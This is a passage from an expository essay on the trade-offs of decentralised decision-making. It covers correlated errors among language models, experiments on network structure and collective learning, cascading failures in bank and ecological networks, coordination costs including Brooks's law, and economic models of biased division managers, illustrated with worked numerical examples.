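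Shared errors limit the value of a vote among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but the vote also gave weaker models as much weight as the best one, which would lower its score even if their errors were independent. The paper also points out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7%.

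Shared errors also make one model a poor grader of another's work. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model accepted wrong answers it would also have given, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

They also simulated hiring by firms that each interview the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a language model. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received none (0.75²⁰). Some of this gap reflects correct agreement, since 20 accurate firms would all reject someone who could not do the job. But when the models undervalue an applicant, applying to more firms helps much less than it would if the firms made their mistakes independently.

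### Learning from ten trials

Separate deciders also try different things, and everyone can then adopt what worked best. Suppose the quality of a seed follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of ten independent choices is on average about 1.54σ better than the mean. Correlation reduces this gain too, because what the choices share cannot make one better than another. If the correlation between choices is *r*, the expected gain is 1.54σ√(1 − *r*), or 1.29σ when *r* is 0.3.

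The district with the best harvest may simply have been lucky. If luck adds as much variance to harvests as seed quality does, the seed that appears best is on average only 1.09σ better than the mean. This is still a large gain, so every district has a reason to copy the winner. But once they all have, one new disease can destroy every harvest, and all ten of next season's trials will use the same seed, so the districts can't find a better one by comparing harvests.

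David Lazer and Allan Friedman examined this trade-off in a 2007 simulation of people searching for solutions to a complex problem. Each person could copy a more successful contact or make a small change to their own solution. Small changes often led to a dead end, where any further small change made the solution worse, though a much better one existed elsewhere. When everyone could see everyone else's solution, good solutions spread quickly, but the group soon settled on a dead end. Groups in which people saw only their neighbours' solutions improved more slowly but did better in the long run.

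Too little contact is also harmful. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, simulated an organisation of 280 people who each started with 100 random beliefs. Each person had six contacts, mostly in the same small group. In every period, each person had a 30% chance, on each belief, of adopting the majority view among contacts who were doing better. The organisation learned fastest when people's contacts were scattered at random, but it reached the best final result when only about 10% of links crossed between groups. The final result was worst when almost no links did, because good ideas could not leave the group that had them.

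*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), a later article based on this work, also found that a moderate number of links between groups was best across differences in problem complexity, staff turnover and the speed of environmental change. In the basic 2006 model, however, people could only combine existing beliefs, so the organisation could not recover any variety it lost. Real organisations can regain variety by hiring newcomers or developing new ideas, which should make fast copying less harmful.

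### Experiments on how fast solutions should spread

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the idea on 180 people with training in statistics. Participants chose which variables to include in a model that predicted, for instance, a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables, there were 16,384 possible models. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting points for 15 rounds. People in one group could all see their group's four best solutions, while those in the other could see only the solutions of four neighbours.

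After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the groups with limited contact. By the end, the groups with limited contact had found the better solution in all eight trials, by an average of 20%. In four trials they found the best possible solution, which the fully connected groups never did. People in both kinds of group tried something new, rather than copying, equally often. The groups with limited contact did better because their members started from more varied solutions and so explored a wider range of new ones.

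An earlier and larger set of experiments by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, *Collaborative learning in networks*, suggested the opposite. In 256 online experiments with groups of 16, networks that spread information quickly did better. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) offers an explanation based on whom people copy. In its simulations of complex problems, slow networks did better when people copied the most successful of three contacts, and fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution among the three. In both cases, people switched only if the copied solution was better than their own. Copying the most common solution slows the spread of a new idea, so the group keeps its variety even when everyone is connected.

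Mason and Watts's participants seem to have been much more likely to copy a solution that several contacts shared. Brackbill and Centola's participants saw a ranking by score and could not keep a solution that was worse than their current one, which encouraged them to copy the best. The explanation fits both experiments, but it was proposed after the first, and neither experiment varied how people chose whom to copy.

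People can also exchange advice, which does not make their solutions alike in the way copying does. In Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson's *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), simulated problem-solvers with different skills either copied a contact's solution or asked what the contact would change in their own. Slow networks did better when the problem-solvers mostly copied, and fast ones when they mostly asked for advice. Copying lowered the quality of the best solution anyone found but raised the average. A ministry that needs a single seed for the whole country should care mainly about the best solution, while ten districts each planting their own choice should care more about the average.

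A compromise is to let people work apart and then mix. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which groups of six tried to discover a series of virtual chemical compounds. Groups that split into three pairs and swapped members twice got further than groups that worked together throughout.

### Waiting for someone else to try

All of this assumes that somebody runs the trials. Each district pays for its own trial, but every district can use the result, so each would prefer a neighbour to go first.

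Suppose a new seed has a 50% chance of being good, and a good one is worth 1 to each of ten districts. A trial costs 0.4 and tells everyone whether the seed is good. A district would gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average from running the trial itself, but 0.5 if another district ran it. If all ten decide at the same moment and behave alike, each must be as well off waiting as testing, which requires a 20% chance that at least one of the other nine runs a trial. Each district therefore tests only 2.4% of the time. The chance that nobody tests the seed is then 78%, even though a trial would be worth 5 to the ten districts together. With two districts, the chance that neither runs a trial is 64%, so having more potential testers makes a trial less likely. If a trial cost more than 0.5, no district would run one unless others shared the cost.

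The districts could avoid this by taking turns or by paying whoever goes first. They could also delay the release of results, which would give the tester a season's advantage over its neighbours. In Brackbill and Centola's experiment, easy copying did not make people explore less, but a failed attempt used up only one of their 15 rounds. A district that tries a bad seed may lose a year's harvest, so it has much more reason to let its neighbours go first.

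## Keeping a local failure from spreading

A blight that starts in one district can destroy its neighbours' crops even if they planted different seeds. The case for spreading authority depends on the assumption that a district which chooses badly loses only its own harvest, which is false when the damage spreads. Risk isolation means arranging the parts so that a mistake in one does little damage to the others.

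A failure that spreads from one part of a system to another is different from the same mistake made everywhere. A blight has to cross from field to field, which gives people a chance to stop it. When a ministry picks a bad seed for the whole country, or several banks hold the same bad assets, the parts fail together without anything passing between them, so isolating one part doesn't protect the rest.

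### Simon's two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished to answer the telephone. Hora makes units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. An interruption undoes only the unit he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

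Suppose each step succeeds with probability *q*, and otherwise the current assembly falls apart. Let *S*ₙ be the expected number of steps needed to assemble *n* parts. Before adding the last part, the watchmaker must have the other *n* − 1 in place, which takes *S*ₙ₋₁ steps, and adding it takes one more. He needs 1/*q* attempts on average and has to rebuild everything for each one, so

*S*ₙ = (*S*ₙ₋₁ + 1)/*q*

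Starting from *S*₀ = 0, this gives 1/*q* + 1/*q*² + … + 1/*q*ⁿ, which adds up to

*S*ₙ = (*q*^(−*n*) − 1)/(1 − *q*)

If the telephone interrupts one step in 100, *q* is 0.99 and Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each unit of ten. He makes 111 units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 steps in all and is nearly 2,000 times as fast as Tempus.

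Simon's own answer was that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, his notes for a computer systems course at MIT, Saltzer (1996) credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with spotting an error in this calculation. Simon correctly estimated that Tempus loses about 100 steps to each interruption and Hora about five, and he used this ratio of 20. But about nine in ten of Hora's attempts finish without an interruption, so he should have used the average number of steps per attempt, successful or not, which is 100 for Tempus and 9.6 for Hora. That ratio is about 10.5, which roughly halves Simon's answer.

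Hora's method also adds steps, because he has to join the units together. Without interruptions, he needs 1,110 steps, compared with 1,000 for Tempus. If the telephone interrupted only one step in 10,000, Tempus would need 1,052 steps and Hora 1,111. Making separate units saves work only if interruptions come more often than about once in 4,800 steps.

Simon was mainly interested in evolution. He argued that complex systems develop much faster when they can be built from parts that are stable on their own, and that this is why so many of them consist of parts within parts. He also suggested, less seriously, that the argument might apply to empires. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the major units from which it had been assembled. As Saltzer points out, an argument about which systems survive is not quite advice on how to design one. A designer may have to choose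 among thousands of plausible ways to divide a system, most of them wrong.

### Walls between the parts

The watchmakers' problem ends once the watch is finished, but the parts of a working organisation keep affecting each other. In Simon's nearly decomposable systems, links are strong within each part and weak between parts. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and is affected only by their overall state over long ones.

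Simon illustrated this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are three rooms with three cubicles each, and one cubicle starts 9 degrees warmer than the rest. A few hours later, its room is about 3 degrees warmer than the other two, which have hardly changed. After several days, the whole building is 1 degree warmer than the cooler cubicles were at the start.

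Departments in an organisation work in a similar way, according to Simon, because most people deal mainly with a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues. He thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature. *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks* (Gilarranz, 2020) supports this for wildlife habitats, which form clusters simply because they are unevenly scattered and animals move between them. But Simon noted that telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances. A bank, for example, can be more exposed to a firm on another continent than to the shop next door.

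The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that the links between parts matter less than the links within them. These links are nonlinear, so their effects need not be in proportion to their strength and are hard to predict in general. He suggested thinking of complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

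The objection is serious because Simon's two properties come from equations in which effects are proportional to causes. Heat fits those equations well. A fixed amount enters the building and becomes less concentrated as it spreads, whereas a blight can grow as it spreads.

### When a failure multiplies

Suppose each failure reaches *k* neighbours that are still sound, and let *q* now stand for the chance that each of them fails as a result. One failure causes *R* = *kq* further failures on average, those cause *R*² more, and so on. Counting the first failure, the expected total is

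1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

as long as *R* is below 1. If a blighted district exposes three neighbours and each has a 20% chance of catching the blight, *R* is 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5 blighted districts. Halving the chance to 10% brings the total down to 1.4.

| Chance that each of three neighbours fails | *R* | Expected failures in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
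| 30% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 40% | 1.2 | no limit |

Precautions prevent the most failures near the threshold. Lowering the chance from 30% to 20% prevents 7.5 failures on average, while lowering it from 20% to 10% prevents only 1.1. Above the threshold, an outbreak may still die out by luck. The probability of this is 56% when the chance is 40%. Otherwise, the outbreak keeps spreading for as long as there are new districts to reach. A country with ten districts soon runs out of new ones, so the formula overstates the number of failures there, especially when *R* is close to 1.

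The model also shows how a weak link can lead to great damage. Suppose a blight has taken hold in 30 districts of one region, and each has a 1% chance of passing it to the next region. The chance that at least one does is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰), and the second outbreak can grow as large as the first. Thicker walls in Simon's building slow the heat, whereas a weaker link between regions makes the blight less likely to cross but no less harmful if it does.

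### What works as a barrier

Quarantine lowers the number of neighbours that a failure reaches, but only if inspectors find the failure early enough. If they find half of all blighted districts before those districts infect others, *R* falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Quarantining a district after the blight has already spread from it has drawbacks but no benefit.

Slowing the spread of a failure helps if someone uses the extra time to fix it. Suppose a district takes a week on average to clear a blight, which would otherwise take four weeks on average to infect any given neighbour. If neither event becomes more or less likely as time passes, the chance that the blight infects that neighbour before it is cleared is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%. Clearing the fields twice as fast, or halving the rate of infection, reduces this chance to 11% and the expected outbreak from 2.5 districts to 1.5.

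Dividing a network into clusters can slow the spread of a failure. *Interaction strength promotes robustness against cascading effects in mutualistic networks* simulated disturbances among species that benefit each other, as plants and pollinators do. Disturbances took longer to affect every species in modular networks, which consist of clusters with few links between them. The share of possible links that were present did not affect how long this took. Modularity only delayed the spread in these simulations, and disturbances still reached every species.

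Reserves make a neighbour less likely to fail when trouble reaches it. A district with a year's grain in store can lose a harvest without defaulting on what it owes to others. Spare capacity does the same when the remaining parts have to take over a failed part's work. Suppose ten identical power stations share a load equally and one breaks down. If all ten were running at 85% of capacity, the other nine would have to run at about 94%. If they were running at 95%, the other nine would have to run at about 106%, and the overload could shut them all down. To withstand one breakdown, each station has to leave at least a tenth of its capacity unused.

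Limited liability means a company's owners can lose no more than they put into it, so its bankruptcy does not drag down their other businesses. The debts it can't pay fall on its creditors instead. Limited liability therefore stops the failure from spreading only if the creditors can afford the loss.

Separating the parts more completely means giving up mutual insurance. If ten districts each have an independent one-in-ten chance of a failed harvest each year and share a granary, four stored harvests will cover all their losses except in the 0.16% of years when five or more fail. If each district keeps its own store and can't send grain to the others, they need ten stored harvests to be safe, as well as ten granaries and ten guards. But weevils in a shared granary could destroy everyone's reserve at once.

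### Banks that lend to one another

Banks face the same choice between insurance and separation when they lend to each other. Before the 2008 financial crisis, influential models implied that more links made banks safer, because more creditors would share the losses from each failure. Other economists treated links as routes for contagion. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed that either view can be right, depending on the size of the loss.

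In the model, each bank earns *a* in a normal year and must first pay *v* to senior creditors, such as depositors. It owes other banks a large sum, and they owe it the same amount. One bank then suffers a loss. If it can't repay the other banks in full, some of them may fail too. In the simplest version, every bank that fails must abandon a long-term project and recovers nothing from it, so the number of failures measures the harm.

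Suppose ten banks each earn 100, owe their depositors 95 and owe other banks 100. Each has 5 to spare, so together they have 50. The table shows how many banks fail, including the one that suffers the loss.

| Who lends to whom | Failures after a loss of 40 | Failures after a loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends equally to all the others | 1 | 10 |
| Banks lend in a ring, each to one other | 7 | 10 |
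| Two separate groups of five, with equal lending inside each | 5 | 5 |

After a loss of 40, the first bank uses its spare 5 and is 35 short. If it owes money to all nine others, each loses about 3.9 and can cover that from its own spare 5. In the ring, the whole shortfall falls on the next bank, which uses its 5 and leaves the one after it 30 short. This continues until seven banks have failed. A loss of 60 is more than the spare 50 in the whole system, and the same links that spread the smaller loss safely now cause every bank to fail.

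The threshold is *n*(*a* − *v*), the number of banks multiplied by the amount each can spare. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, if debts between banks are large enough, then for losses below this threshold the fully connected network is the safest and the ring is the most fragile. Above it, both are as fragile as any network can be, and networks with only weak links between some groups of banks are less fragile. If *p* banks suffer equal losses at once, the threshold for each loss is divided by *p*. In the example, two losses of 30 would be as dangerous as one of 60.

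Separating the banks into groups limits the number of failures by leaving the first bank's depositors with more of the loss. After a loss of 60, they lose 35 if the banks are in two groups and only 10 if all ten are connected. After a loss of 40, they lose 15 with two groups and nothing if all ten are connected. The model measures welfare as the sum of everybody's returns, which reflects abandoned projects but not who bears the losses. A government that has to compensate depositors may therefore judge the two arrangements differently.

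These results complicate the case for limiting how much one bank may lend to another, as the Dodd–Frank Act does in the United States. Such limits encourage banks to spread their lending over more partners, which Acemoglu and colleagues warn may be counterproductive if losses are large. Their warning is hard to act on because regulators would need to know in advance how large the next loss will be. The model also leaves out other ways trouble spreads between banks, for instance when one bank sells assets in a hurry and lowers the value of everyone else's. The threshold is a theoretical result that Acemoglu and colleagues didn't test on real banks.

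The model supports part of Cilliers's objection. A bank absorbs a loss up to some limit and then fails, so effects are not proportional to causes. If they were, the ring would be as stable as any other network in which all banks owe and are owed the same amount. But links between groups are still safe if they are weak enough, because the small loss that crosses them is less than the next bank can absorb. Weak links seem to protect well against losses that people can divide and absorb, but less well against things that reproduce.

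### Experiments on springtails and seaweed

Ecologists have tested similar ideas by wiping out local populations of small animals, an experiment nobody can run on real banks. *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz et al., 2017) reports an experiment on springtails, tiny wingless soil animals, in networks of linked habitats. In highly modular networks, the effects of losing one population stayed within its cluster of habitats.

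Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues described the method in an earlier conference report, *Networks on the workbench* (2014). Hundreds of springtails moved freely between habitats while image-recognition software tracked their numbers. The researchers then removed most of the animals from one habitat and compared other habitats that were the same number of links away from it. Those in the same cluster as the damaged habitat had fewer animals than those outside it. Distance alone can't explain this difference, so it is good evidence that the clusters themselves limited the spread of damage.

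The evidence on the drawbacks of clusters is less consistent. The 2014 report found no relation between modularity and the total number of animals. In the simulations published in 2017, modularity helped only when something disturbed the network and otherwise held back population growth. Similarly, Hora's extra steps slow his work when the telephone seldom rings.

In *Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks*, Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in the sea. They set up three networks, each with three clusters of plots covered by large seaweeds, and thinned the seaweed along corridors between the plots. They then cleared four plots in one cluster so that low-growing algal turf could establish and spread. The turf spread mainly to untouched plots in the same cluster. In a simulation, modular networks also resisted the turf better than randomly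 linked ones.

Links can save a population as well as endanger it. *Habitat connectivity buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations* used the same species of springtail and found that links between habitats helped protect populations from dying out in severe droughts. Animals from a surviving population can move into an empty habitat, just as the ten districts can send each other grain. *Exotic Plant Infestation Is Associated with Decreased Modularity*, a study of prairie plants and their pollinators, suggests that an intermediate level of modularity may be best, but the study had no suitable data to test this.

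The experiments therefore support using clusters to protect against damage that starts in one place, and links when hardship can strike anywhere. They give little guidance on how many links to cut. Martins, Garcia-Callejas and colleagues (2024), in *The propagation of disturbances in ecological networks*, point out that how far ecological disturbances spread is still largely unknown. There is even less reason to expect those distances to apply to banks or ministries.

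### Why separate authority is not separation

Districts that choose their own seed are still connected by the river, the roads and the mill. If one district's choice brings in a blight, the others are as exposed as they would be if a ministry chose the seed. A centrally run system can also have well-isolated parts. A ship has one captain, for example, but its watertight compartments keep a leak in one from flooding the others.

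Separate decision-makers may create too many links, because each weighs only the effects on itself and those it deals with directly. In a working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu and colleagues modelled banks that chose whom to lend to. A bank took account of the harm its failure would do to its immediate creditors, because they could charge it more for riskier behaviour, but it ignored the harm to its creditors' creditors. Under the contracts they studied, the resulting network was efficient with two or three banks, but with more than three it could carry too much risk, whether losses were small or large.

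The districts have a similar problem with quarantine. Suppose a blight has already destroyed one district's harvest and would spread to an average of 1.5 others. The blighted district gains nothing by closing its roads and loses whatever trade it has left. Closing them would save the other nine districts an average of 1.5 harvests between them, so they could afford to pay the blighted district to do it. But they would have to agree on who pays what while the blight was still spreading.

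## The cost of coordinating many deciders

The districts have to talk to one another before they can agree on who pays for a quarantine. If ten districts all consult each other, they need 45 links, because each has nine partners and each link joins two districts (10 × 9 / 2). If they report to a centre instead, they need ten. An eleventh district adds ten links to the first arrangement and one to the second. With 100 districts, consulting each other takes 4,950 links, compared with 100 for reporting to a centre.

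This makes a simple case for having a centre, but talking is only part of coordination cost. The cost also includes the compromises districts make and the losses where their choices still don't fit together.

### What a count of links leaves out

Suppose each conversation takes an hour and nobody can hold two at once. The ten districts can hold five conversations at a time, so they finish all 45 in nine hours. The centre has to hold its ten conversations one after another, which takes ten hours, and then announce a decision. The districts are no slower, but they use 90 hours of people's time, compared with 20 when the centre consults each district. The number of links therefore indicates the amount of work better than it indicates the delay.

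Many decisions don't need every link. To avoid overloading the mill, the districts only need to know how much they will plant in total. They can work this out by passing a running sum from one district to the next, which takes nine links, and then passing the answer back. Counting links also leaves out how much communication each one needs, which may be a single number a year or a month of argument.

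### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers need training from people who are already behind schedule, and each newcomer is one more person everybody else has to communicate with.

Suppose each member of a team works 40 hours a week and spends one hour with each of the other members. A team of *n* people then has *n*(41 − *n*) hours left for the work itself. Ten people have 310 hours, 20 have 420, and 30 have only 330. Time per person falls with each added member, but the total grows until the team has 20 people. Brooks's law is about total output, whereas most of the evidence is about output per person.

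Researchers have mainly studied open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, because its records show who changed what and when. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) summarises evidence from 58 major projects with more than 30,000 developers, in which output per developer fell strongly as teams grew. Psychologists call this the Ringelmann effect, after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported it in 1913. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) found the opposite in 164 projects, where output grew faster than the number of contributors.

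The first set consisted of popular projects with more than 50 active developers, while the second was a random sample with many small teams. It is also hard to say who belongs to an open-source team. A core group may write up to 90% of the code, while many others contribute once and leave. Counting someone who corrects a single line as a team member lowers the average output per member, even though nobody works more slowly.

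Small teams may well gain from growing. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by Murić and colleagues of software projects on GitHub with fewer than 20 contributors. Output grew faster than team size, but the effect weakened once teams had more than ten members. Teams were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and the others helped occasionally, much like the "surgical teams" that Brooks described.

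Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed about how team size affects productivity. They started with more than 125 million GitHub repositories and found that only 1.4% were original, collaborative projects. Most of these had tiny teams, so a simple random sample would have included few large ones. The researchers instead sampled from ten ranges of team size, from two people to 1,711, and ended up with 201 projects. Individual productivity fell clearly as teams grew, but less careful choices of data and measures could make the relationship look positive.

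Gote and colleagues could explain the fall by changes in who edited whose code. This suggests a large team can avoid some of the loss by dividing its work so fewer people have to change the same code.

Two other studies add some doubt. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three influential studies of software projects, using four different programs to extract the data. Two of the conclusions held with all four programs, but the third depended on which program was used. *Brooks' versus Linus' Law* (Schweik, English and colleagues) found that open-source projects with more programmers were more likely to succeed. But promising projects also attract programmers, so the extra people may not have caused the success.

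There is fairly good evidence that each person gets less done in a large team. The evidence that adding people reduces a team's total output is much weaker, and open-source projects seldom have deadlines.

### Planning and duplicated work

Time spent on coordination can also save work. In 1940, Stuart Rice asked why the head of an electric utility should have to report payroll or staff numbers to six federal offices on 12 different forms. Patacconi (2005) quotes this complaint in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*. In his model, a manager who divides a task among subordinates must choose between spending time planning and letting them repeat some of each other's work.

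For example, suppose five officers carry out a soil survey that needs 100 hours of work. Without planning, they waste 30 hours on fields that a colleague has already covered. Ten hours of planning cut the waste to 10 hours, and another ten hours cut it to 5. The survey takes 130 hours in total with no planning, 120 with ten hours of planning and 125 with twenty, so the manager should spend ten hours on planning and accept some duplication.

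In a larger hierarchy, an hour of planning at the top can prevent duplication throughout the organisation, while an hour from a department head helps only one department. Patacconi shows that senior managers should therefore spend more time coordinating than junior ones, which matches surveys of managers. The difference disappears when only speed matters. Department heads can all plan at the same time, so an hour of planning by each of them delays the work by just one hour. In the model, coordination therefore moves down the hierarchy as work becomes more urgent. The model assumes that everyone shares the organisation's goal.

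### Two districts with one goal

The cost of compromise is easiest to see with two districts. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be their local needs, for instance how far the ideal sowing date in each district is from the usual one. The needs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the dates actually chosen. The districts share harvesting machines, so they also lose something if the dates differ. Their total loss is

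(*d*₁ − θ₁)² + (*d*₂ − θ₂)² + 2δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

where δ measures how much matching matters. There are four simple ways to choose the dates. The losses below are for δ = 1.

A fully informed centre chooses the dates that minimise the total loss. Setting the derivatives to zero gives *d*₁ + *d*₂ = θ₁ + θ₂ and *d*₁ − *d*₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂)/(1 + 4δ). At δ = 1, the first district's date is 0.6θ₁ + 0.4θ₂, and the second's is 0.4θ₁ + 0.6θ₂. Each date misses the local need by 0.4 times the difference between the needs, and the dates differ by 0.2 times that difference. The loss is therefore (2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.04)(θ₁ − θ₂)², or 0.4(θ₁ − θ₂)². The expected value of (θ₁ − θ₂)² is 2, so the expected loss is 0.8.

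When districts decide locally, each knows only its own need and expects the other's date to be zero on average. Its best choice is to lean toward that average by choosing θ/(1 + 2δ), which is a third of its need when δ = 1. Each district then misses its need by two-thirds of that need, which adds 2 × 4/9, or 0.89, to the total loss. The difference between their dates has variance 2/9, which adds another 2 × 2/9, or 0.44. The total loss is 1.33.

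A centre with no local information sets both dates at the average of zero. The dates match, but each district loses 1 on average, so the average total loss is 2.

When local deciders ignore each other, each chooses exactly what it needs, so the only loss comes from the mismatch between their choices. That loss is 2 × 2 = 4.

| Weight on matching (δ) | Informed centre | Local, leaning to average | Uninformed centre | Local, ignoring each other |
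|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.90 | 2 | 40 |

Local deciders who lean toward the average do better than an uninformed centre however much matching matters, but those who ignore each other do worse than that centre once δ is above 0.5. Much of the damage people blame on decentralisation may therefore come from local deciders ignoring each other.

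Most centres have partial knowledge of local needs. If reports explain a share *F* of the variance in those needs, the centre's expected loss at δ = 1 is 2 − 1.2*F*, and it does better than the leaning districts if *F* is above 56%. In the earlier pest example, where conditions persist at 0.9 per period, reports two periods old would be good enough. At δ = 10, *F* needs to exceed only 9%, so reports 11 periods old would be good enough. At δ = 0.1, *F* needs to exceed 97%, so with any delay in the reports the centre would do worse than the districts.

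This comparison puts the districts at a disadvantage because it assumes they don't communicate. If they exchanged the reports they would have sent to the centre, they could choose the same dates as the centre would, and also use their up-to-date local knowledge. So if everyone has the same goal, the case for a centre depends on how much effort it takes for the districts to communicate. That effort is small for two districts, which need one link, and larger for ten, which need 45 to connect every pair.

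### Why managers exaggerate

Division managers usually care more about their own division than about the others. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization*, the economists Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek add this self-interest to the two-district model. Each division bears its own local loss and half the loss from mismatch. Each manager gives weight λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, where λ is between ½ (no bias) and 1 (complete selfishness). Headquarters gives both profits equal weight.

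Managers can send messages freely, but nobody can check whether the messages are true. Headquarters also can't promise in advance how it will use them, so the earlier result that a centre can copy any delegated arrangement doesn't apply.

Suppose δ = 1 and a completely selfish manager has a need of 10. He expects the other division's need to be zero. If headquarters believes the truth, it chooses 6 for him and 4 for the other division, and his division loses (6 − 10)² + (6 − 4)² = 20. If he could make headquarters believe his need was 15, it would choose 9 and 6. His loss would fall to 10, while the other division's would rise from 20 to 45.

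Headquarters knows that he has this incentive, so it won't take a report of 15 literally. The manager can credibly convey only a range. Ranges are narrow for needs close to the average and wide for extreme ones, because the temptation to exaggerate grows with the need. In this example, the widest range runs from 27% to 100% of the largest possible need, so headquarters can't tell a fairly ordinary problem from an emergency.

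Managers also exaggerate to each other, but for a different reason. A selfish manager wants the other division to fully match his own preferred choice. If matching matters little, the other manager will hardly adjust, so the first has a strong reason to overstate his need. He can exaggerate less when matching matters a lot, because the other manager already wants a compromise about halfway between their preferred choices.

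Headquarters responds in the opposite way. As matching matters more, it moves both decisions closer to a compromise and adapts less to either division, so managers push harder. The table shows what Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek's formulas give when managers are completely selfish and all needs within a fixed range are equally likely.

| Weight on matching (δ) | Belief a manager with need 10 would like headquarters to hold | Belief he would like the other manager to hold | Variance headquarters can't learn | Variance the other manager can't learn |
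|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 120 | 3% | 23% |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 19 | 21 | 14% | 15% |

Managers always tell headquarters at least as much as they tell each other, but headquarters' advantage shrinks as matching becomes more important. Divisions may therefore do better to decide for themselves even when matching matters a great deal, which is the paper's main result.

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek prove that decentralisation outperforms centralisation at every δ above zero if λ is between ½ and 17/28, which means that managers value their own division's profit up to about 1.5 times as much as the other's. Decentralisation also performs better with any amount of bias if matching matters little enough. Centralisation performs better when managers are strongly biased and matching is important. If managers care only about their own division's profit, centralisation performs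 better once δ is above about 0.2.

| Weight on matching (δ) | Headquarters decides, λ = 1 | Divisions decide, λ = 1 | Headquarters decides, λ = 0.6 | Divisions decide, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.332 | 0.315 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.839 |
| 10 | 1.116 | 1.144 | 1.027 | 1.027 |

Who decides has little effect on the loss. With completely selfish managers and δ = 1, letting the divisions decide raises the loss by about 9%, and the gap is smaller in the other cases. Communication matters much more. At δ = 1, selfish managers who talk lose 1.00, while well-meaning ones who don't talk lose 1.33. The model probably overstates the benefit of talking, because its messages take no time and real conversations do.

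Rantakari (2007), in *Essays in Organizational Economics*, independently analysed a similar problem and also found that the gap between the two arrangements is not largest when coordination matters most. They perform almost equally well at both extremes, because managers have little reason to mislead headquarters when coordination hardly matters, and little reason to mislead each other when it matters more than anything else. A mixed structure can be better than either when the divisions differ enough in how much they need to coordinate.

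Decentralisation performs less well if one manager can choose first. The first manager adapts closely to local needs, knowing that the second will have to follow, so the second has more reason to exaggerate before the first one chooses. Centralisation then performs better whenever matching the two decisions is important enough, unless the managers have no bias. However, for any level of importance, decentralisation still performs better if the bias is small enough.

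### General Motors' committees

The historian Alfred Chandler thought that large companies needed a hierarchy of managers to coordinate them, and that without one they were little more than federations of independent offices. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, gave its divisions a great deal of authority and tried to coordinate them through committees.

In 1923, Sloan set up the General Technical Committee so that engineers from different divisions could exchange information and settle differences. It sometimes approved a new device or recommended a policy, but the general managers kept control of their divisions' work. Sloan called the committee "the mildest kind of organization" and wrote that people came to know it as a seminar.

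Sloan also changed managers' incentives. Before 1918, General Motors' division managers had contracts that gave them a share of their own division's profits, whatever happened to the rest of the company. Sloan observed that a manager could raise his division's profits by acting against the company's interests. The new Bonus Plan rewarded people for their contribution both to their division and to the company as a whole. In the model's terms, the plan lowered λ. Sloan thought it mattered almost as much as the system of coordination in making decentralisation work.

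The oil company BP did something similar in the 1990s. John Browne, who headed its exploration division, split the division into almost 50 largely independent units. Their leaders concentrated on their own results, so BP created groups where they could share information and began to reward them for helping other units. People with excellent results who seldom helped others could keep their jobs, but their careers tended to stall.

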